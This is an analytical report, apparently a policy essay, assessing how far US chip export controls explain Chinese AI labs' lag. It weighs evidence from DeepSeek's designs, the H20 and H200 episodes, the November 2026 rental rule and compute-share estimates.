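DeepSeek's design choices after it got better chips may be the best evidence available. Numerical traces that Will DePue found suggest that DeepSeek started training both V4 models on Blackwell chips, though it may have done some of the training on others. V4-Pro uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token than V3 and compresses its cache further, so these designs did not depend on the H800. However, DeepSeek removed the limit on how many servers each token could reach. That would fit a move to Blackwell racks, in which 72 chips share fast links, but the new wave schedule may also have made the limit unnecessary.

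A stronger test would compare Chinese labs with different access to chips, such as DeepSeek and ByteDance, at the same point in time. If chip shortages push labs toward efficient designs, the better-supplied lab should adopt these methods later or less fully. Records of which designs a lab tested, when, and on which chips would be even better evidence. Comparing Chinese labs with the leading American ones is difficult because the American labs rarely publish their designs.

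Broader evidence is weaker. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) find in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that research on subjects such as compression and efficient inference grew more in China than in the United States after the 2022 controls. They count papers on these subjects, not their share of all AI papers, so general growth in Chinese AI research could produce the same result. They describe the relationship as an association.

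The evidence suggests that the controls led to some engineering specific to the H800 chip and made efficiency more urgent. DeepSeek would probably have adopted mixture-of-experts, compressed attention and 8-bit training without the controls, though perhaps later.

### Do the savings defeat the controls?

These savings mean a lab needs less compute to reach a given level of capability, which weakens controls meant to keep China below that level. With the 758 H100s that a data centre can still provide to Chinese companies without a licence, a lab could repeat V3's training in about five months. The same chips would need more than four and a half years to complete the 30.84 million GPU hours used to train Llama.

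These savings do much less to close the gap with American labs, because those labs can use the same published methods. A technique that halves everyone's costs leaves the lag unchanged. If only Chinese labs had it, the lag would shrink by about three months until American labs adopted it. Zhipu's use of DeepSeek's sparse attention shows that a competitor can adopt a published technique with little extra training. American labs can also keep their own improvements secret while reading what Chinese labs publish, so open publication may help American labs more than Chinese ones.

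Better chips can run the same methods more efficiently. DeepSeek had to write special software to scale 8-bit numbers in small groups on the H800, and the extra work took up some of the chip's time. Blackwell chips support this kind of scaling in hardware.

Hardware also sets some speed limits that better software cannot remove. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 could generate a theoretical maximum of 67 tokens per second for a user if its experts communicated over the network between H800 servers, and about 1,200 if they used the links in a Blackwell rack. The difference matters for reasoning models, which generate many tokens both in use and during post-training.

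Labs tend to use efficiency gains to build more ambitious models. DeepSeek used V4's efficiency to let it process million-token texts and reason for longer, and the model still needs a lot of computing power. Even on its own tests, DeepSeek put V4-Pro's reasoning three to six months behind the frontier.

### Open weights and the shortage of chips for users

A lab that publishes its weights lets other companies serve the model on their own chips. Mint argued in summer 2025 that this is why Chinese labs are so committed to open release. Moonshot had just apologised that its Kimi K2 model was very slow, and DeepSeek had reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar problems. Both labs could leave some demand to outside hosts such as Hugging Face, a New York company that can buy Nvidia chips freely.

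This arrangement appears to remain legal under the November 2026 rule, which restricts providing computing power to Chinese companies, because an American host that runs a Chinese model for American customers isn't providing computing power to a Chinese company. But the lab can't use the host's chips for its own research, and it may earn nothing from the host's customers.

The companies' behaviour only partly supports the scarcity explanation. DeepSeek and Moonshot have little capacity and publish their best models, while ByteDance, which has far more, keeps its main Doubao models closed. But Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, has also released many strong models openly, as Mint acknowledged, and Meta and OpenAI have published weights without facing export controls.

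Motives other than chip shortages could explain why Chinese labs release open weights. A lesser-known lab can use open weights to attract developers, and foreign customers who would not send data to China can run the model themselves. Beijing also encouraged open-source technology before the chip controls. Jin and colleagues trace this policy to 2015, and the five-year plan for 2021–2025 made it part of national digital strategy.

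A lab with too many customers can also charge more. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot did not price Kimi K3 as a discount alternative to American models. But Moonshot also planned to release the weights, which would let other hosts undercut its price. Releasing them would be an expensive way to deal with excess demand if Moonshot had no other reason to do so.

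Jin and colleagues also studied how often developers copied software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the weeks around four American policy decisions. For projects related to language models, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project in their Chinese group and 0.012 in their American one. However, they assigned users to a country by the time of day, counting everything up to hour 17 as Chinese. If the times are in UTC, as GitHub's public records are, the Chinese group includes activity from the European working day and the morning in New York. Another problem is that one of the four decisions was the CHIPS Act, which mainly subsidised American factories. Even without these problems, the study would show only that developers wanted open models, not why labs released them.

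DeepSeek's planned data centre could provide a better test of the scarcity explanation. If the company installs the 160,000 Huawei chips it wants for inference, it will need outside hosts much less. If it then keeps its best models closed, that explanation would look much stronger.

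## Have the controls caused the gap?

The controls have probably caused part of the gap, but not most of it. They have made compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, and people inside the labs report that shortages have slowed their work. But American companies also spend far more on computing, which could produce a gap of this size by itself. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed if Nvidia had kept selling freely, so every estimate of the controls' effect relies on indirect evidence, such as the trend over time, a sudden change in supply, or a comparison between labs.

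### The gap did not grow as the rules tightened

The United States tightened its chip export controls in October 2022, October 2023, December 2024 and April 2025. Over roughly the same period, the measured gap shrank from 14 months in early 2024 to under six months in spring 2025. On its face, this suggests the controls had no effect.

The 14-month gap is hard to blame on the export controls. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before the first rule came out, so the American lead already existed. For most of the following year, until October 2023, Chinese labs could also legally buy the A800 and then the H800, which computed as fast as the chips they replaced.

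The later narrowing is weaker evidence, because a chip rule takes a long time to affect models. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on H800s, a chip Washington had restricted more than a year earlier. If other labs had similar stocks, the 2023 rule would have begun to hurt them in 2025 at the earliest. The gap grew from under six months in spring 2025 to about eight months a year later, which fits a delayed effect. But a change of two months is hardly larger than the measurement error, and smuggling and foreign rentals were growing at the same time.

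A steady gap is also compatible with the controls having a large effect. If China would have had three times as much compute without them, the lag formula implies that the gap would have been about five months shorter. The chart would look the same whether the controls prevented that narrowing or Chinese companies simply expanded at the American pace.

### The H20 stop of 2025

A sudden change in chip supply is a better test, because the labs don't choose its timing. From April to July 2025, Nvidia could not sell the H20 in China. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, published that summer, describes slow responses, usage limits and dropped connections as chip shortages reached the data centres that serve users. Meanwhile, Chinese labs kept producing strong models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 in July.

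That is what one would expect from losing the H20, which is good at inference but poor at training. The stop showed that a chip shortage can degrade a service. It was a bad test of whether a shortage delays new models, because it lasted three months and a lab needs longer than that to develop one.

The larger companies also found substitutes. Relaying a Financial Times report in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, Jacobs writes that Chinese companies steadily moved training to Singapore and Malaysia after the April restriction on the H20. The data centres there used chips from the A100 and H100 families, so the restriction may have led some labs to better training hardware. DeepSeek stayed in China because it had stockpiled many Nvidia chips before the bans.

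People who think the stop worked often cite the delay to DeepSeek's next model that summer, but reports disagree about its cause. The Information reported that DeepSeek wanted to avoid the slow service that had embarrassed Moonshot. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) attributes the delay to a failed attempt to train on Huawei chips, a move government officials had encouraged. If Semafor is right, Beijing's industrial policy was at least partly responsible, although Beijing might have pushed Huawei's chips less if Washington had not restricted Nvidia's.

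The end of the stop is no more useful as evidence. Washington agreed in July to allow H20 sales again, but by mid-August Beijing was warning companies against the chip over security and quality concerns, so analysts never saw what Chinese labs would do once the supply returned.

The Huawei episode provides one useful comparison because the lab and the project stayed the same while the chips changed. Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*, citing unnamed people, reports that DeepSeek made progress once it turned to Nvidia chips for some of the training. If the account is accurate, worse chips delayed DeepSeek, and any policy that left it with only those chips would delay it too.

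### Early effects of the November 2026 rule

The rule on rented chips threatens access to the hardware that several Chinese labs use for pre-training, so it should eventually be a much better test than the H20 stop. For now, most of its effects come from people anticipating it. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) adds that, under guidance issued on 1 December, BIS will review their applications case by case.

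The delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is the most widely reported early effect blamed on the chip rule, but the rule has not caused the delay so far. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, says Zhipu had planned to release the model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of the report's two sources said American safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay, and predicted that the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites Reuters but attributes the delay only to reduced access to chips.

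Moonshot has more to lose, because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so at that pace K4 would be due around January 2027. A person with knowledge of the company told Reuters that K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot expects major releases to come 12 or more months apart, instead of six, if it loses all its foreign compute.

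That is the most specific forecast of the rule's effect, and it describes a worst case for one company. Moonshot is looking for compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. But European data centres fall under the same rule, so Moonshot could rent only about 750 H100s from any one of them without a licence. The Information reported that Moonshot had also dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

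The gap between the two countries may grow by less than Moonshot's delay, because the gap depends on whichever Chinese lab is ahead. According to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, DeepSeek is already training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. If V5 turns out well, a delay to Moonshot's K4 would have less effect on the gap.

The rental market reacted within days, though the price data are hard to interpret. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, relies on Ronit Jain, head of the New York startup Liquid Compute. He said Asian data centres with Chinese customers had spare capacity and were trying to sell it to Americans. On his company's index, the price of renting a B300 fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. But Jain said the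 price had already been falling during October, before the rule, and it was still 58 per cent higher than a year earlier.

Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* cites a CNBC interview with a second dealer, Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, who also linked a rise in listings to the rule. He said sellers were discussing thousands of B300s, and one company had named the restrictions as its reason for selling. Both men match buyers with spare chips, so they are well informed but also have an interest in publicity. Other evidence supports their accounts. Bankers are reconsidering loans to Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance, and the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries.

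Chinese companies had some warning, because a scandal in early November involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed made them expect tighter rules. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reports that some tried to reserve capacity abroad while traders in China stockpiled restricted chips. If those efforts succeeded, they will soften the effect in early 2027, much as earlier stockpiles did.

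If Chinese companies had been renting 5 per cent of the world's compute abroad and lost all of it, the gap would eventually grow by nearly two months, according to the lag formula. If American labs took over all of those chips, the increase would be just over two months. The 5 per cent is an assumption, because nobody has measured the rentals.

### How to tell the chip rule from the distillation defences

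The American labs' new defences against distillation could also widen the gap in 2027. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu among the developers responsible. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two measures affect different stages of development. Distillation mainly supplies data for post-training, so the defences against it should soon slow updates to existing models. Losing rented chips should slow the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models, but that effect will take longer to appear. By this reasoning, late updates in winter 2026–27 would suggest that the defences were working, and a shortage of newly pre-trained models later in 2027 would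 suggest that the chip rule was working.

The labs also differ in how exposed they are to the rule. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on foreign data centres, while other Chinese developers train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic chips. If the rule matters, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind other Chinese labs as well as American ones. Comparing them with DeepSeek would rule out causes that affect all Chinese developers equally, such as a change in the economy or a new technique.

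Even this comparison has a weakness, because the distillation defences don't affect all labs equally either. One of Reuters' sources said Moonshot had already begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. Researchers would need to know how much each lab relied on both resources before the autumn.

### Did the labs with Blackwells do better?

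Will DePue's study of numerical traces found a Blackwell trace in Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Hopper traces in the latest models he tested from Zhipu and Xiaomi. In August 2026, K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. In September, after the index changed its method, Xiaomi cited scores of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 45 for GLM-5.3 and 44 for K3, SiliconANGLE reported. On these scores, the newer Blackwell chips gave Moonshot no advantage.

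Using the scores this way is a problem because Soha reports the Hopper results without naming the versions that DePue tested. GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro may not have been among them, and Zhipu or Xiaomi could have moved to other hardware for its newest model.

Even if both models did start on Hopper chips, the comparison would be between generations of chips, not amounts of compute. K3's estimated 4,500 Blackwells can do about as much work as 11,000 H100s, so a lab with that many Hoppers could match that compute. Evidence that a lab used Hoppers also doesn't show that it obeyed the controls. All three labs face the same restrictions, so their equal scores are consistent with the controls holding all three back. The comparison does suggest that a lab can reach this level without the newest chips if it has enough older ones.

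Countries that face no such restrictions make a more informative comparison. Companies in Europe and Japan can buy nearly any Nvidia chip, yet all countries other than the United States and China together have only about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's figures. Every company that Tom's Hardware lists as having a model between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro is American. Unrestricted access to chips is evidently not enough to reach the frontier. Whatever holds back European and Japanese labs, most obviously a lack of capital, may hold back Chinese ones too. The comparison is imperfect because China has more large technology companies and more AI engineers than most of these countries.

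### What Chinese executives report

Several leading Chinese researchers discussed the gap at a conference in Beijing in January 2026, and most blamed chips. Tang Jie, founder of Zhipu, said the truth may be that "the gap is actually widening." Inc. Russia, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that he also warned against judging the gap by released models, because American companies have many they have not made public.

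Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, guessed that a Chinese company had a 20 per cent chance or less of overtaking the likes of OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. He also said that the leading American companies had ten to a hundred times as much compute and devoted much of it to next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its own just to meet customer demand. A compute shortage could plausibly delay a lab in this way, by forcing it to give up many of the experiments that would improve its next model.

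Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to lead Tencent's AI work, was more hopeful and thought a Chinese company could be the world leader in three to five years, as had happened with electric cars. He called chip-manufacturing capacity the main bottleneck, but he also described a problem that selling China more chips would not directly fix. He said Chinese researchers were expert at getting the most from a small number of chips but too unwilling to take the risks needed to find the next big idea.

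These speakers had reasons to blame a chip shortage. At the time, Chinese companies were waiting for Beijing's permission to buy H200s, and complaints about a shortage strengthened their case. It is also more comfortable to blame hardware for falling behind than one's own decisions. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek had the same incentive when he blamed the chip bans in 2024. Tang's remark is more credible because it went against his interest. Zhipu had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, and its investors would have preferred to hear that the gap was closing.

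Later reports from less senior staff agree with the executives. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said in the Hindustan Times article that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of compute. Since mid-November DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, reportedly to free chips for training. Moonshot apologised in October for restricting use of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

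All this is good evidence that chip shortages slow Chinese labs, but it is poor evidence of how much of the shortage the controls caused. American labs also want more chips, and the rising rental price of the B300 suggests that demand exceeded supply worldwide for most of 2026. None of the speakers estimated how many months the controls had delayed Chinese labs. Lin's 20 per cent was his estimate of the chance of overtaking the leaders, and he might have given a low figure even if Chinese labs had unlimited access to Nvidia chips.

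### Money, talent and Beijing's own limits

UBS analysts estimate that China's main internet companies made about $57 billion in capital investments in 2025, roughly a tenth as much as their American peers. If compute were proportional to spending, the formula would predict a gap of ten months, longer than the measured one. So the difference in spending could explain the entire gap. The actual ratio of compute is about seven to one. It can differ from the spending ratio because companies accumulate chips over several years, and because a Chinese company that rents compute abroad records an operating cost instead of an investment.

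But the controls are partly responsible for low spending. A company can't invest in chips that nobody is allowed to sell it, and Mint reports that the controls have discouraged many Chinese companies from pursuing the most advanced AI. These companies apply existing models to everyday uses instead. Treating low investment as a wholly separate cause would understate the controls' effect.

Black-market prices help to separate the effect of the controls from that of a shortage of money. If Chinese companies were short only of money, restricted chips would sell for about the same price in China as elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that they sell there for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Some buyers are therefore willing to pay much more than an American company would, and they would presumably buy more at the normal price. The premium also means that each yuan spent on smuggled chips buys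 only half to two-thirds as much compute as it would at the manufacturer's price.

Money is still a limit. The Hindustan Times article describes an industry struggling to make profits. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the gap "could persist for quite some time" and pointed to the high cost of large training clusters. He may have preferred an explanation that did not credit American policy, but these clusters are expensive. DePue puts the cost of the cluster behind a single model like Kimi K3 at $200 million to $300 million, while Zhipu and MiniMax raised a little over $1 billion between them when they went public in January 2026.

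Talent and electricity are less likely causes of the gap. According to the Hindustan Times article, China matches or beats the United States in engineering talent and access to energy, but is at least ten years behind in making the best chips.

Beijing itself has also reduced the supply of chips. In January 2026, officials told some companies to buy H200s only for "necessary" uses such as advanced AI research. The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would have raised China's stock of about two million H100 equivalents by 30 per cent, which is worth about a month by the formula. If Beijing is holding them back, that month is not due to American policy alone. But China's government might worry less about dependence on Nvidia if Washington had never cut off the supply.

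### The strongest cases on each side

The best argument that the controls have worked is what Chinese companies do to avoid them. They pay smugglers a large premium, send engineers abroad with hard drives, and rent foreign data centres. Epoch AI's study of job postings suggests that Chinese companies rarely choose domestic chips for pre-training large models, despite years of official encouragement. Companies would not accept this expense and trouble if the restricted chips made little difference. Mint notes that the arrangements abroad typically leave Chinese developers with fewer chips and more inconvenience than their American competitors.

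This shows that the controls hurt, but not necessarily by much, because companies will pay a lot to avoid even a small delay. A lab that expects to lose customers by releasing a model two months late may pay double for its chips. Evasion also reduces the harm, so the remaining effect is smaller than that of a fully enforced restriction.

Critics argue that the controls leak so much that they are pointless. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Chinese labs, notably Tencent, use restricted chips and find ways around the rules, and it calls hardware-centred controls futile. Evidence of leaks is not enough to show this, because the controls are futile only if China would have no more compute without them. Smuggled compute makes up about a third of China's total in Epoch AI's central estimate, and even with it China has a seventh as much compute as the United States.

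Another argument relies on successes by restricted companies, but the example of Zhipu is weak evidence for it. An opinion article, Hindustan Times' *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, notes that Zhipu released a competitive model, GLM-4.5, about six months after Washington put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025, and that the model runs on only eight H20s. Eight chips are enough to run one copy of the model, but training it took far more. The H20 is also an American chip, so the example hardly shows independence from American hardware. And six months is too short for a blacklisting to have much effect on a company that already had its chips.

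Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the controls spurred China to develop its own chips and open-weight models. If so, the controls could lengthen the gap now and shorten it later. Several experts who expect the November rule to work hold a version of this view. Chan predicts that the gap will widen in the near term while China's industry becomes less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

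### How many months have the controls added?

Published estimates of the delay don't help much. Tom's Hardware gives a figure of nine months without explaining how it got it, and that figure also includes the effect of the distillation defences. Moonshot expects six extra months, but that is a forecast for one company.

The lag formula can at least show what one would have to assume to attribute the gap to the controls. The result depends on what share of the world's compute China would have had without them. Nvidia's past sales provide a rough upper limit. In November 2023 the company told investors that China and other restricted countries had been contributing 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. The table assumes that any extra compute for China would have come out of the American share.

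| China's share of world compute | American share | Lag from the formula | Added by the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the present share) | 72% | 9 months | None |
| 15% | 67% | 7 months | 2 months |
| 22% | 60% | 4 months | 4 months |

The first row applies if Chinese companies could not have afforded more chips anyway, which the black-market premium makes unlikely. The last row assumes that China would have kept buying its 2023 share of the world's chips. But some of its purchases that year were probably stockpiling, and American companies have since increased their spending enormously. The middle row is the most plausible, so the controls have probably added about two months to the gap, with four as a reasonable upper limit.

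This estimate could be too low for two reasons. First, the formula counts only the amount of compute, but controls also make that compute harder to use by scattering it across countries and forcing labs to adapt their software to several kinds of chip. Second, the table bases its estimate of what China would have had on Nvidia's past sales alone. Without any controls, TSMC could have made Huawei's Ascend chips and Huawei could have bought South Korean memory for them, so China's share might have been larger than Nvidia's sales suggest.

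## Would selling China older chips preserve the lead better than withholding them?

Selling older chips would probably shorten the American lead. The chips would immediately add to Chinese compute. The main promised benefit is that sales would weaken Huawei by taking its customers, but Huawei already sells everything it can make. The United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 in 2026, but Beijing turned most of the chips away, so the trial is better evidence of Chinese policy than of what large sales would do.

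### The case for managed sales

Under managed sales, Washington lets China buy limited numbers of chips that are a generation or two old and withholds the newest. The best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, whose company would profit. In written remarks to Congress on 1 December 2026, reported in HeadTopics' *Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026), he accepted some limits on security grounds but argued that a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry.

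Supporters of the sales expect Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips to keep writing programs for Nvidia's CUDA software. Money spent on H200s wouldn't go to Huawei, and some of it would pay for Nvidia's research. The sales would also give Washington leverage, because it could threaten to stop them. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials came to favour "managed access" after concluding that broad bans were speeding up Chinese chip development.

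The software argument is the strongest of these. A lab that stays with Nvidia does nothing to improve Huawei's rival software. Paul Triolo accepts this even while explaining why Beijing would refuse the H200. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) quotes him as writing that large purchases "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives" and weaken the incentive to adapt software to Chinese hardware.

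Managed sales are meant to keep Chinese companies attached to Nvidia, and four years of export controls have not ended that attachment. In October 2026, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price.

The argument about Huawei's revenue is weaker. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output, so if one company buys H200s instead of Ascends, another will buy the Ascends. Prices suggest demand is well above supply. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is over $110,000 per chip, which few buyers would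 pay if they could get enough good Chinese chips.

### The case for withholding

Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, called the decision to sell the H200 "nuts". The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued that Chinese companies could link many H200s to rival a cluster of Blackwells, though at a higher price, and use them to train better models and compete with American cloud providers abroad. It said the companies would drop Nvidia once Chinese factories caught up. If so, the sales would give America leverage only until then, and the chips would help China in the meantime.

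Selling China older chips would add to its total compute unless the sales reduced Huawei's output by at least as much. To estimate roughly how large that reduction would have to be, suppose Nvidia sold China 600,000 H200s, each worth one H100 equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 880,000 H100e in 2026. The sale would have to reduce Huawei's output by two-thirds for a year, or by nearly a quarter for three years, to leave China with no more compute. China would also have the H200s before it lost the Huawei chips. Lost revenue could slow Huawei's investment, but the Chinese state could replace the money.

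Opponents also think that Beijing will pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington sells. Brookings compares chips with payment cards. In the early 2000s, China refused to license Visa and Mastercard for domestic payments, although their networks were better, so that its own UnionPay could grow. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not process a domestic payment there until 2024, and Visa was still waiting for a licence in mid-2026. This is good evidence of Beijing's patience, but the same policy may not work for chips, because making advanced chips, unlike running a card network, relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

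The answer therefore depends mainly on whether imported chips replace Chinese ones or add to them, how much Huawei's software suffers when labs use Nvidia, and whether Beijing will let its companies become dependent on American chips. The evidence on the first question favours withholding chips, and the evidence on the second favours selling them, though nobody has measured that effect. The answer also depends on how soon a lead in AI might become decisive. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) supported looser controls in February because AI progress seemed to have reached a plateau, but Epoch AI's capability index has kept rising since.

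### What happened to the H200

When President Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, he said the government would receive 25 per cent. An earlier deal on the H20 had promised it 15 per cent of revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the chips pass through the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them to the United States for testing and pays a 25 per cent import tariff before they go to China. Some commentators still regard the payment as an illegal fee for a licence. The January 2026 rule added the conditions on volume, testing and customer checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

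Nvidia planned to ship an initial 40,000 to 80,000 H200 chips to China from existing stock by mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Beijing had not agreed to the plan. Its officials held emergency meetings and considered making companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each H200. Brookings reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but that Nvidia had sold them no H200s by mid-May 2026.

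Beijing had learned from the H20 that Washington could cut off supply. Washington banned the chip in April 2025, which led to a $5.5 billion write-off for Nvidia, and allowed it again in July. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that when Beijing then told companies not to buy the chip, Nvidia stopped production, although it had promised Chinese customers about 700,000. Brookings argues that Chinese officials expected Washington to take away the H200 too, once their companies had learned to make competitive models with it. This is a serious problem for the bargaining argument, because the power to cut off supply makes the sales attractive to Washington but unattractive to Beijing.

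The Information reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should give priority to Chinese chips for inference. For Washington, this is close to the worst way to divide the market, because Chinese companies would use American chips for training, where Huawei's Ascend chips are weakest, and Huawei would keep the inference customers it can already serve.

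Some chips did reach China. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that this was about 2 per cent of the company's revenue. According to CNA, several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. At an assumed $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 H200s. It can't be the price of the Hong Kong stockpile, because that would be only $4,000 per chip.

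On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Her announcement came five days after Huang resigned over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and a day after BIS released its rule on rented chips. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, thought Nvidia was trying to reassure regulators. The company also had little to lose by stopping shipments. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out that China had largely refused deliveries before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

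Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after 11 days, and he testified to Congress at the start of December. He told House committees behind closed doors that some American AI chips had reached China illegally, which he had previously denied, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). At a public Senate hearing two days later, he acknowledged that these included Nvidia chips, inside computers that other companies had resold. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible but was still investigating.

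In early December 2026, the American rule still allowed licences for the H200, but Nvidia had stopped shipping it and Beijing had not approved large imports. Congress may end these sales altogether. Two bills that would add controls on chip exports, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, have bipartisan support. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had successfully lobbied to keep such limits out of the previous year's defence bill, and that supporters of the limits were trying again (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

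Trump is still open to managed sales. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November he suggested China might be allowed to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

### How much compute would the H200 add?

At the end of 2025, China had about two million H100e. Based on Epoch AI's shares, the United States had 7.2 times as much, or 14.4 million. The table uses the lag formula with effective compute growing 15-fold a year, and assumes the American stock stays the same.

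| H200s delivered | Basis for the number | China's stock (H100e) | US-to-China ratio | Gap shrinks by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.0 million | 7.2 | |
| 50,000 | Five companies with 10,000 each | 2.05 million | 7.0 | 3 days |
| 200,000 | Upper end of the approvals reported in July | 2.2 million | 6.5 | 2 weeks |
| 600,000 | The Hong Kong stockpile | 2.6 million | 5.5 | 5 weeks |
| 2 million | $50 billion of sales at $25,000 each | 4.0 million | 3.6 | 3 months |

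The last row uses Huang's figure for the size of China's AI market, which he complained in 2025 was closed to American companies. It is an extreme case in which Nvidia captures the whole market for a year. The volume cap would probably prevent this, because to sell China two million H200s, Nvidia would have to sell four million to American customers, and the chip is now two generations old.

The table overstates the effect of deliveries made now, because both countries have added chips since 2025. If both stocks have doubled, 600,000 H200s would shorten the gap by under three weeks and two million by just under two months. But the table also leaves out the H200's advantage in inference.

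The few H200s China let in have therefore made almost no difference to the lead. Sales on the scale Huang wanted could matter much more. A loss of two or three months would cancel the roughly two months the controls have probably added to the gap.

### Lost sales and allied suppliers

If withholding chips preserves the lead better, the remaining question is whether the United States can bear the cost for long. China's falling share of Nvidia's revenue overstates the company's losses. Nvidia's annual sales in China, including Hong Kong, rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion between 2021 and 2024, but China's share fell because sales elsewhere grew much faster. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) puts that share at 26 per cent in 2021 and 7.6 per cent in the first nine months of 2025.

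The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on rented chips could cost Nvidia another $44 billion to $62 billion next year, roughly a tenth of its revenue at the current rate. Kress expects no effect on total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. Nvidia made $65.3 billion in profit in one quarter while selling China almost nothing from its main product line, so it hardly needs Chinese customers to pay for its research. It could need them more if the worldwide chip shortage ended.

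Selling chips to China may make allied suppliers less willing to accept export controls. The United States can stop Nvidia's sales by itself, but it relies on the Netherlands and Japan to withhold chipmaking machines and on South Korea to withhold memory. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate in June 2026 that controls on the machines were crucial to keeping the American lead. Yet the United States was asking allied companies to give up Chinese customers while it licensed Nvidia to sell finished H200 chips in China and collected a quarter of the price. This weakened the American case for allied restraint, even though few of the chips reached China.

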